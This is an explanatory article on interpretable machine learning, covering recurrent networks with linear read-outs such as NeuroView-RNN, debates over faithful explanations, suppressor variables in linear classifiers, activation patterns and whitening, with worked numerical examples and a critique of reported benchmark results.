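# Recurrent networks and linear classifiers built to be interpretable, and whether their explanations hold up

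## What it means for a model to be interpretable by design

Interpretable machine learning is the study of models whose workings a person can follow. A linear regression is one such model. It multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, so anyone who has the list of numbers can recompute a prediction by hand. A neural network is usually much harder to follow, because it passes its input through many layers of multiplications and nonlinear functions, and the numbers in between have no agreed meaning. Some researchers train an ordinary network and then run a separate method on it to find out which inputs mattered. Others build the network so that part of its own computation can serve as the explanation, and they call such a network interpretable by design.

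Recurrent networks are a hard case for both camps. They process a sequence one step at a time, and their users often want to know which step determined the output.

### Recurrent networks and the linear read-out

A recurrent neural network handles data that come in order, such as a heart trace, a sentence or the frames of a video. At each time step t it takes the current input x(t), a vector of numbers, together with a second vector left over from the step before, the hidden state h(t−1). From these two it computes a new hidden state. Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, write the simplest version as:

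h(t) = φ(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b)

W and U are matrices and b is a vector. Training sets all three, and the network uses the same values at every step. The activation function φ acts on each entry separately. The simple network of Barberan and colleagues uses the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The hidden state starts at zero.

To classify a sequence, an ordinary recurrent network runs to the last step, T, and multiplies the last hidden state, h(T), by another matrix, V. The product V·h(T), called the linear read-out, gives one score per class, known as the logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes, logits of 4 and 2 become about 88% and 12%.

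The two most common variants of the recurrent network are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). At each step, a GRU computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old hidden state it keeps. An LSTM also has gates, and it carries a second vector, the cell state, which helps it hold information over many steps.

The read-out is easy to follow in all of these models, but it receives only h(T), and by then the network has mixed every earlier input into a single vector. In a sequence of 100 steps, the input from step 1 has gone through W and φ another 99 times. Because φ is nonlinear, there is also no unique way to divide its output among its inputs. Suppose two inputs each add 2 to the number that enters a sigmoid. The output is 0.98 with both inputs, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.5 with neither. Removing one lowers the output by 0.10,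 while removing both lowers it by 0.48, so the effects of the two separate removals add up to less than half the effect of removing both together. NeuroView-RNN is one attempt to address this. It passes every hidden state to the linear classifier, so that each time step has its own weights.

### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) distinguish interpretable-by-design models, which they call intrinsic, from post hoc explanations. The designers of an intrinsic model constrain its architecture so that the architecture itself provides the explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a method applied after training, and the model's designers need not have planned for it. A common post hoc method takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input, on the idea that an input matters if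 a small change in it would change the prediction a lot. According to Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, the terms "inherently interpretable", "ante-hoc", "self-interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" all mean the same thing.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for building explanations into models because a post hoc explanation can only approximate the model. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. An explanation could also match all the model's outputs but use different features to reach them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant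 will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear model can give weight to race even if COMPAS itself does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

She adds that an approximate account is not good enough for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, because people have to check the model and combine its output with information it doesn't include. A judge who could read the COMPAS model would notice that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys contain at least one error.

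The argument also depends on transparent models often losing little or no accuracy. Rudin reports that a list of three rules does about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. She suggests that simple models might commonly do this well because finite data usually allow a large set of models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. She calls this the Rashomon set, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

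The first of these claims is strongest against explanations presented as a replacement for the model. A gradient is instead a correct measurement of something narrow, and Rudin's complaint about heat maps of this sort is that they leave out too much. She shows two nearly identical maps for a single photograph, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Her evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns, like age or number of arrests. She acknowledges that the choice of algorithm does make a difference for images and speech, where the inputs are raw pixels and sound files. Recurrent networks are often used on signals that are closer to sound files than to tables like these. For images, she can point to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes and are roughly as accurate as the black boxes they derive from,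 but that is evidence about one design.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already challenged the assumption that a simple form makes a model easy to understand. He argues that a model can be transparent in several senses: a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning by itself (decomposability), or we understand the training procedure and know, for instance, that it converges to a single solution. Linear models do well on the last of these but not always on the first two. A linear model with enough inputs is harder to work through than a small neural network, and one with heavily engineered inputs has parts that mean nothing to a reader. Even with sensible inputs, the weights can be fragile. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may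 be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Weights can also mislead when an input is a suppressor variable, which gets weight only because it cancels noise in another input.

A linear read-out over hidden states has both problems. With 200 time steps and 32 hidden units, it has 6,400 weights for each class, and none of the units is labeled with what it represents.

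Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explicitly disagree with Rudin. They argue that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable must pass the same tests as a post hoc method before anyone trusts it. Their example is attention, a layer that averages the hidden states using weights the network computes for each input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, but several later studies cast doubt on that.

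Rudin and her critics disagree less than it seems about what these models compute. An attention layer does compute a weighted sum using the weights shown to the reader. But Madsen and colleagues explain that readers take this sum to be over words when it is over hidden states, and the recurrent layers underneath can mix words together or move information from one position to another. Designers usually constrain only part of the model and leave the rest opaque. Ji and colleagues similarly warn that when a network has an explicit term for each feature's contribution, those terms may, without further constraints, reflect spurious correlations or interactions among several features.

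One approach is to constrain every part of the model. Pinto and Paquette (2025) try this in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, using a small convolutional network that detects students who exploit a tutoring program, for example by guessing, instead of solving the problem. They push the network's weights towards 0 or 1 so that each filter can be read as a pattern of actions ("asks for help, then answers wrongly"), and no learned parameters remain outside the filters at prediction time. This design directly answers Madsen's objection, but Lipton's still applies because the network has 2,048 filters to learn with.

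### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Disputes about explanations can concern their faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how correct it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much it helps someone do a stated task, such as predicting the model's output or catching its errors.

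Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but have nothing to do with how it reaches its answers. The system classifies text and highlights the words that supposedly drove the decision, but it actually highlights random content words when the classification is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users distrust the outputs with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions than they would without the highlights. The explanations are also plausible whenever the classification is correct.

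Pinto and Paquette, following an earlier framework, hold that an explanation must be both faithful and intelligible to be useful. The punctuation example shows that this requirement is too strong when the task is only to tell good outputs from bad. It is much more reasonable when the task depends on the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who believes an explanation of a defendant's risk score. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Conversely, a printout of 6,400 weights could be perfectly faithful to the read-out but too hard to understand to be useful.

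They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to assess how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs. Any explanation other than the model itself loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails.

### Weights, contributions and two kinds of effect

To ask what a model's output depends on, one has to say what changes and what stays put. A recurrent network with two time steps and a single hidden unit is enough to show why. Let its hidden state follow

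h(t) = ReLU(0.5·h(t−1) + x(t))

where ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let the read-out use both hidden states, with a weight of −1 on the first and 3 on the second:

score = −1·h(1) + 3·h(2)

For the inputs x(1) = 2 and x(2) = 1, the first hidden state is 2 and the second is 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. The score is −2 + 6 = 4.

A weight in the read-out is the same for every example. A contribution is the weight times the value it multiplies, so it depends on the example. Here the contributions are −2 and 6. If the first hidden state were zero, its contribution would also be zero, but its weight would still be −1.

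The contribution of −2 is the first time step's direct effect on the class score. If we delete that term from the read-out and hold everything else fixed, the score rises from 4 to 6. The total effect also includes any changes in what is computed from the input, and here it is positive. If we set x(1) to zero, h(1) becomes 0, h(2) drops to 1 because it no longer receives anything from the previous step, and the score falls from 4 to 3.

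| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden state | 2 | 2 |
| Weight | −1 | 3 |
| Contribution | −2 | 6 |
| Change in score if the read-out term is set to zero (direct effect) | +2 | −6 |
| Change in score if the input is set to zero (total effect) | −1 | −3 |

So the first input raises the class score overall, but its own term in the read-out is negative, even though that term is computed exactly. The second hidden state's term adds 6 points, of which only 3 come from the second input and the other 3 from step 1. With a single hidden unit and a linear activation, one can work this out by hand. A trained network has dozens of hidden units and a nonlinear activation function, and someone who sees only the read-out cannot tell how much of a hidden state came from earlier steps.

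### How researchers test explanations

The most common check is the deletion test, also called erasure. The experimenter removes the parts that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score or the accuracy falls. Removing almost anything does some damage, so the result means little unless it is compared with removing the same number of parts at random. Deleting a term from a linear read-out always changes the logit by exactly that term's contribution, so that version of the test cannot fail and gives no information about the input. A test that deletes part of the input can fail, but Madsen and colleagues explain that the partial input is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may do worse for that reason and not because information is missing. One remedy is to include such partial inputs in training. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the whole procedure assumes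 the parts of the input contribute independently, and in a recurrent network they generally don't.

There are no known correct explanations of real models to check an explanation against. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) regard this as the central obstacle to comparing methods. Synthetic data provide a substitute. The experimenter plants a signal at a known place in otherwise meaningless sequences, trains the model, and checks whether the explanation points there. Planting the signal establishes where the information is in the data, but it establishes what the model used only if there was no other way to solve the task.

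A check that takes less work is to train the same architecture again from a different random seed, meaning different starting weights, and compare the explanations. Researchers dispute what it means if two networks make the same predictions but their explanations disagree. By one common standard the explanations are unfaithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg show that this standard assumes that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Rudin would expect otherwise, because if many different models fit the data equally well, each may have its own faithful explanation. She even counts the variety as an advantage, because an expert can pick the model that is easiest to read. The variety is less welcome to someone who wants to learn which moments in a heart trace matter in patients, not just in a model.

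Researchers can also deliberately train a model to match another model's predictions while giving different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work on attention that did this. Seth and Sankarapu note that developers can also tune an explanation to score well on a particular metric without making it reflect how the model decides.

Pinto and Paquette list several kinds of experiments with people. Participants may choose the explanation they like best, which measures little besides plausibility. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would need to change for the output to change. Pinto and Paquette consider both simulation tasks rigorous tests of faithfulness and understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of human studies in general. They argue that people can't judge by inspection whether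 an explanation is faithful, and that better performance at the end task may only mean that the explanations look nicer when the model is right.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn something close to forward simulation into a formal definition. A model is interpretable to a given user if two routes lead to the same place. On one route the model computes its output and somebody translates that output into the user's terms. On the other, somebody translates the input into the user's terms and the user works out the answer:

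translate(model(x)) = user(translate(x)), for every input x

Their illustration uses pictures of the digits zero and one. The model receives two features, which the user understands as "is a one" and "is red", and produces an output the user understands as "is even". Given a picture that is neither a one nor red, the model outputs 1, meaning "even", and the user also concludes that the digit is even. If the model and user agree on only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. The definition compares only their answers, so a model can satisfy it even if the user reaches the same answers by different reasoning.

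Checking the condition directly is infeasible for inputs of realistic size. Even a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require a small set of intermediate variables, or concepts, that keep all the information relevant to the task. They also require a sound translation, meaning that any object that fits a description in the model's vocabulary also fits the translated description. They concede that finding concepts that lose no information is difficult. A recurrent network's hidden state might compress the input in this way, but its entries come with no translation.

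## What the weights of a plain linear classifier mean

Weights can be a poor explanation even of a linear classifier applied directly to two inputs, the kind of model they should explain best. The classifier has no hidden states and no nonlinear function to mix the inputs, and it picks a class by whether their weighted sum is above or below zero. But an input can get a large weight while carrying no information about the target, and two models can make identical predictions with completely different weights.

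### Suppressor variables

Suppose the target is a signal that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. One sensor records the signal with noise on top of it, and a second sensor picks up only the noise:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from this example. The weights (1, −1) solve the task perfectly:

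score = 1·x1 − 1·x2 = signal + noise − noise = signal

If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the score is 1. If the signal is −1 and the noise is still 3, the inputs are 2 and 3, and the score is −1.

x2 is independent of the target, but its weight is the same size as x1's, so a reader who takes weight as a measure of information would wrongly conclude that both inputs are equally informative. If the noise follows a normal distribution with variance 1, a classifier that uses only x1 is right about 84% of the time, one that uses only x2 is right half the time, and one that uses both is always right. x2 helps only in combination with x1, which makes it a suppressor variable. For example, x1 = 2 could come from a signal of 1 and noise of 1, or from a signal of −1 and noise of 3, and x2 distinguishes the two cases.

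The suppressor's weight can be the larger in magnitude. If the second sensor records the noise at a tenth of its strength, the perfect weights become (1, −10). Rescaling both inputs to the same variance, a common precaution, only changes the weights in the original example to about 1.4 and −1. The noise in the two sensors also doesn't need to be identical. If their noise has correlation c and standard deviations s1 and s2, Wilming and colleagues show that the best weight on x2 is −c·s1/s2 times the weight on x1, so x2 gets zero weight only when the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated.

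*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical version of the example. In it, a physiological marker tracks a disease perfectly, except that its baseline differs between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. Subtracting the baseline improves diagnosis, so the model gives weight to sex, and a clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. The same thing happens in brain imaging, according to *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018). A linear classifier that works out from a brain scan what a person is looking at can put a large negative weight on a voxel (a small cube of the scan) that contains no information about the picture, because that voxel shares noise with one that does.

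### The activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in a 2014 article on brain imaging. They convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes the relationship in the opposite direction. A weight is the change in the score when one input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. An entry of the pattern is the average change in an input when the score rises by one unit. The formula is

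A = Cov(x)·W·Cov(s)⁻¹

where Cov(x) is the matrix of variances and covariances of the inputs, W holds the weights, and s is the model's output. With a single output, Cov(s) is simply its variance.

In the example with noise of variance 1, x1 has variance 2 because it contains both signal and noise, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The output equals the signal, which also has variance 1. The two entries of the pattern are therefore

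for x1: (2·1 + 1·(−1)) / 1 = 1

for x2: (1·1 + 1·(−1)) / 1 = 0

The entry for the suppressor, x2, drops to zero because Cov(x)·W is the covariance of each input with the score. The score here equals the signal, and x2 is independent of the signal.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the right score is 2·x1. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1), (100, −98) and every other pair that adds up to 2 produce this score. More data cannot distinguish between these pairs, so the training procedure determines which one the classifier gets.

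Many procedures add a penalty for large weights, known as regularisation. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, over (2, 0), whose squares add up to 4. The LASSO instead penalises the sum of absolute values, which is 2 for all three pairs, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that it may then pick one of the inputs arbitrarily. Without a penalty, the final weights depend on the starting weights. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the error, always changes these two by the same amount because their inputs are identical. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training from (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1.5, 0.5).

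A weight of zero does not show that an input is uninformative, because the classifier may be using a copy of that input instead. Exact copies are rare in practice, but near copies are common (neighbouring hidden states in a recurrent network can be an example), and with them, different sets of weights fit the data almost equally well. A different training sample or penalty can then change the weights a lot while barely changing the predictions.

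The models are still different models, as becomes clear if the second sensor breaks and reads zero.

| Weights | Score when both inputs are 1 | Score when x1 = 1 and x2 reads 0 | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The weights correctly predict what happens in each case. The activation pattern is the same for all three models, even though one doesn't use x1 and another doesn't use x2.

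Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, make this objection in general form. Anyone who has the inputs and the model's predictions can compute the pattern without knowing the weights, so models that predict alike will have similar patterns even if they rely on different inputs.

They demonstrated this by training two linear models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They forced one model's weights to zero outside a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, and allowed the other model weights in only one hemisphere. Both models had an average error within 6% of an unrestricted model's. Their activation patterns looked very similar, and both marked regions as important where the weights were zero. This is a serious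 problem for anyone who wants to know which parts of a scan a model relies on, but it matters much less for studying how brains change with age, since the patterns also resembled the map of age effects that Mauri and colleagues estimated directly.

Their own method keeps the two maps apart. It first estimates a generative map, w_G, of how much each voxel changes with age, along with the covariance C of the remaining noise. It then computes the weights for prediction:

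w_D = C⁻¹·w_G

For two inputs whose noise has variance 1 and correlation 0.8, with signal only in x1, the generative map w_G is (1, 0) and the prediction weights are about (2.8, −2.2). In the formula, the negative weight on x2, the suppressor, comes from the noise covariance C, and x2 has zero weight in w_G. However, reading w_G as the effect of age on the brain requires assuming that age causes the brain changes, not the reverse, and that no unmeasured factor affects both. The first assumption is safe for age but less so for many other targets.

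### Tests on data with known answers

To see how much suppressors affect explanations, Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark in which they knew where the information was. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. All pixels had correlated noise. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to help remove the distractor from the upper left. For each dataset, they trained linear classifiers on 800 images and held back 200, and they repeated the experiment at five signal strengths. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate.

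They then tested whether each explanation method ranked the pixels with signal above those without. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel ranks above a randomly chosen other pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With no signal in the data, every method scored around 0.5, as expected. With stronger signals, the activation pattern and three related methods approached 1. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example, levelled off at about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input and measures how much worse the model performs. SHAP, which averages an input's effect over different combinations of the other inputs, scored in between.

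The raw weights also marked the upper right corner as important, even when the signal was strongest. They were still far from the worst explanation. When Wilming and colleagues scored the neural-network methods on individual images, the gradient, which equals the weights in a linear model, came third, behind two methods derived from the activation pattern.

This test favoured the activation pattern, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is statistically associated with the class, and the activation pattern estimates that association. The pattern's high score shows that the estimate works with 800 training images, but not that it explains a particular model's behaviour. The two pattern-based methods that did best on individual images had a similar weakness. Their maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image itself. Wilming and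 colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these maps. They also caution that the numbers may not carry over to other data, and that they studied only linear problems.

In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues reach much the same ranking with algebra. For two inputs with correlated noise, they derive a formula for the importance each method assigns to the suppressor. Gradients, LIME, SHAP in its usual forms, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision) all assign it nonzero importance. The activation pattern assigns it exactly zero, as do a few other methods that use the correlations in the training data.

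An explanation that calls the suppressor, x2, important would also pass a deletion test. In the opening example, removing x2's term leaves a score of signal + noise, and accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. Removing x1's term leaves only noise, and accuracy falls to 50%. The test gives the right answer about which inputs the model uses, but the wrong one about which inputs are related to the target.

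### Whitening the inputs

Suppressors get their weight because inputs are correlated, so one idea is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested four kinds of whitening and a related technique, partial regression, which replaces each input with the part of it that the other inputs cannot predict.

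Their images were again 8 by 8 pixels, and the task was to tell a T-shaped block from an L-shaped one. They used one linear version of the task and three nonlinear ones, including one that moved and rotated the shapes. The background was either independent noise or noise smoothed so that nearby pixels were correlated. They trained a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network to at least 80% accuracy, then checked whether 16 explanation methods highlighted the pixels of the shape.

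Correlated backgrounds made the explanations worse, and whitening often made them better. On average across all tasks and methods, three of the whitening techniques nearly restored the quality explanations had with independent noise. The fourth technique and partial regression helped less, and the benefit varied a lot between explanation methods. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection. If the data contain more independent sources of signal and noise than there are inputs, the transformation has to mix some of them together, which can make explanations worse.

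They also analyzed the two-input case mathematically and found that all four whitening techniques left some weight on the suppressor. Only partial regression reduced it to zero. They expect partial regression to fail at this with more inputs, which fits its weak results on the images.

Even where the method succeeds, with two inputs, it only moves the subtraction of x2 from the classifier into the preprocessing. In the opening example, the part of x1 that x2 cannot predict is x1 − x2, which equals the signal, so the classifier needs only this new first input, with a weight of 1. Written in terms of the original sensors, the whole system still has the weights (1, −1).

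### Facts about the model and facts about the data

The weight on a suppressor still describes the model correctly. If x2 rises by one unit and x1 stays the same, the score falls by exactly one unit. An engineer deciding whether to remove the second sensor needs to know that the model uses x2. The weight is misleading only if it is read as a fact about the data. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can be useful, for instance in debugging, but they consider it insufficient without knowledge of the data the model was trained on.

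In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) go further and question what it means for a model to use an input. Their example is X1 = Y − X2, where the target Y is independent of X2. Weights of (1, 1) recover Y exactly, so the output is also independent of X2. They argue that even an intervention on X2 would not change the output. This is true of the total effect, because raising X2 by one lowers X1 by one and the changes cancel. The direct effect is still one unit. If a clerk entered X2 one unit too high and left X1 as it was, the output would rise by one.

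The difference matters in practice when the input is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may put weight on such an attribute to remove its influence from another input, such as a test score. A regulator who saw the weight and demanded its removal could then make the model's outputs depend more on the attribute. In the opening example, deleting x2 likewise makes the score depend on the noise, changing it from the pure signal to signal + noise.

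The same paper distinguishes users by whether their questions are about the model or the data. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs is asking about the model, and the weights are the right thing to consult for that. A physician checking that a model relies on biologically relevant features is asking about both the model and the data, as is a regulator who wants to know why a protected attribute has weight. Scientists looking for the causes of a disease are asking mostly about the data.

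Most users outside software development probably have the second question in mind, at least partly. Wilming and colleagues believe that people who are told a feature is important usually assume it is statistically related to the target. They observe that when a method highlights a brain region as important for predicting a neurological disease, researchers typically discuss the region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. A doctor might also wrongly reject a good model because it gives weight to something unrelated to the illness. These are examples, not survey evidence of what users usually want, and Haufe and colleagues recommend that developers use interviews and questionnaires to find out before they design an explanation.

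## NeuroView-RNN and its linear classifier over every hidden state

NeuroView-RNN's classifier weights multiply the hidden states of all the time steps, not the inputs. They describe the class scores as exactly as the weights of the two-input classifiers above do. A group at Rice University developed the design and first tried it on networks for images.

### NeuroView for images

*NeuroView* (Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) removes the last layer of an image network and connects every unit in every remaining layer to one very wide linear classifier. Each unit therefore has its own weight for each class, so even a unit in an early layer can affect the class scores directly, rather than only through later layers as in an ordinary network.

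A unit here is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of values. NeuroView passes the values through a sigmoid and then keeps either the maximum or the mean of each grid. Barberan and colleagues call the sigmoid step soft vector quantisation. It is a smooth version of recording each unit as either on or off. If q is the resulting list of numbers, the prediction is

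class probabilities = softmax(W·q + b)

For VGG11, a standard image network, q has 2,752 entries, one per unit. The network and the classifier train together from scratch.

The extra connections do little harm to accuracy. In classifying scenes into ten types, ResNet18 scored 93.7% in its ordinary form and 93.1% as a NeuroView network. AlexNet, an older network, improved from 79.6% to 89.6%. The other pairs in the paper differ by 2.5 points or less.

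One of these pairs is close to the recurrent case. The task was to recognise an object from 12 pictures taken at different angles. The usual design keeps only the maximum of each feature over the 12 views, which discards which view it came from. The NeuroView version gave each view its own network and its own weights, and accuracy rose from 90.9% to 91.6%. NeuroView-RNN treats time steps in much the same way, except that all the steps share one recurrent network.

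### From hidden states to class scores

The recurrent part of NeuroView-RNN can be a simple recurrent network, a GRU or an LSTM, and it runs over the sequence as usual. It produces T hidden states, h(1) to h(T), with n numbers in each. The model then applies a ReLU to each number:

q(t) = ReLU(h(t))

Next it joins all T vectors end to end into one long vector, Q, with n·T entries, and multiplies Q by a single matrix. That matrix consists of T blocks, V(1) to V(T), and each block has one weight for every combination of hidden unit and class. The multiplication therefore splits into a sum over time steps:

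logits = V(1)ᵀ·q(1) + V(2)ᵀ·q(2) + … + V(T)ᵀ·q(T)

(The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.) Each term is a vector with one number per class, which is the time step's contribution to that class's logit.

Barberan and colleagues compare this with the usual read-out, V·h(T), and with average pooling, which uses the mean of all the hidden states:

logits = V·(h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T)) / T

Apart from the ReLU, classifying from only the last hidden state, h(T), and average pooling over all the hidden states are both special cases of NeuroView-RNN. The first results when every block of classifier weights before the last is zero, and the second when all the blocks are equal.

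According to Barberan and colleagues, the usual recurrent networks lack a link between time steps and class scores. This is true of networks that classify from the last hidden state, but average pooling also splits the logits exactly by time step, because step t adds V·h(t)/T. NeuroView-RNN adds a separate set of weights for each step. Separate weights make sense if a step number means the same thing in every sequence, as in recordings that always start at midnight, where step 8 is always the same time of day. They make less sense for movie reviews, where the eighth word could be anything.

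### An example with three steps

In a simple example, a network has one hidden unit, three time steps and two classes, A and B. For one sequence, the hidden values after the ReLU are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden value | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Weight for A | 5 | 1 | 2 | |
| Contribution to A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Weight for B | 1 | 2 | −1 | |
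| Contribution to B | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.2 |

The softmax turns the logits of 2.8 and 0.2 into about 93% for A and 7% for B.

The largest weight for class A is at step 1, but the largest contribution is at step 3, where the hidden value is nine times as big. Someone who looked only at the weights would pick the wrong step for this sequence. Barberan and colleagues argue that the weights explain the decision because Q is the same for every class, so only the weights can make one class score higher than another. This holds when comparing classes, but not when comparing time steps, because the hidden values differ from step to step.

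Even the contributions to A can mislead if one ignores B. Step 2 adds 0.5 to A's logit but 1.0 to B's. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so step 2 counts against A. It lowers A's logit relative to B's by 0.5, while steps 1 and 3 raise it by 0.4 and 2.7, which gives the total difference of 2.6. For the same reason, adding 10 to both classes' weights at step 1 would leave every probability unchanged but make step 1 look overwhelmingly important for both classes.

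The ReLU removes negative hidden values, so each weight's contribution is either zero or has the same sign as the weight. Without it, a positive weight could lower the score, because hidden values in a GRU or an LSTM lie between −1 and 1. If the value at step 3 were −0.9, for example, the weight of 2 would contribute −1.8. NeuroView's sigmoid also prevents negative values, but it turns a value of 0 into 0.5, so a unit with a value of 0 still contributes half its weight, whereas with the ReLU it contributes nothing.

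The classifier loses some information in exchange, because the ReLU turns hidden values of −0.9 and −0.1 both into 0. The recurrent network still passes the original value to the next step, so the information may reach the classifier later. In the simple recurrent network, the ReLU changes nothing because the sigmoid already keeps every hidden value positive.

### Accuracy

Barberan and colleagues tested the design on 20 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series from sensors, medical devices, image outlines and other sources. They trained each kind of recurrent network (simple, GRU and LSTM) with each of the three read-outs, using 32, 64 and 128 hidden units, and report the best of the three sizes for each combination.

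The best NeuroView model beat the best ordinary one on 14 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. The losses were all under 1.3 points, and several of the wins were large. On Adiac, which has 37 classes, the best NeuroView model scored 74.68% and the best ordinary one scored 49.61%. On Wine, they scored 100% and 79.62%.

They give one result per size, without the spread over random seeds, and they seem to have picked the best size by its test accuracy, which inflates the scores. Some of the test sets are tiny. Rock has 50 test series, so the scores of 82% and 74% there correspond to 41 and 37 correct answers. The NeuroView LSTM itself went from 82% with 32 units to 74% with 64. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes two runs of the same deterministic method that differed by as much as 6% on some datasets because one copy of the data had six decimal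 places and the other eight.

The largest gaps are too big for this to explain. On each of seven datasets, the best NeuroView model was ahead by at least 10 points, and the worst of the nine NeuroView results was higher than the best of the 18 ordinary ones.

Barberan and colleagues also don't explain how they chose 20 of the archive's 128 datasets. Dau and colleagues show why this matters with a deliberately bad method that discards the first quarter of every series. They could list 20 datasets on which it improved a standard classifier, but on the 85 datasets then in the archive, it won on 19 and tied or lost on 66. The bad method's largest gain on the chosen 20 was about 7 points, so a lucky selection might explain NeuroView-RNN's number of wins but is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

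The large gaps more likely arose because some of the ordinary networks barely learned the task. On OliveOil, which has four classes, 15 of the 18 ordinary results are exactly 40%, as if the networks had given every series the same label. The simplest method that Dau and colleagues report gives each test series the label of the most similar training series. It is right 61% of the time on Adiac and 65% on ChlorineConcentration, and no ordinary recurrent network in the comparison reached either figure.

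NeuroView-RNN did slightly worse on text. When classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, a NeuroView GRU scored 90.12% and an ordinary GRU 91.87%. The gap was about the same with two other ways of turning words into vectors. Barberan and colleagues blame the padding that their model needs to bring all reviews to the same length. Another possible cause is that a weight for the 40th word is of little use when the 40th word has a different role in every review. They did not run an experiment that could separate the two causes.

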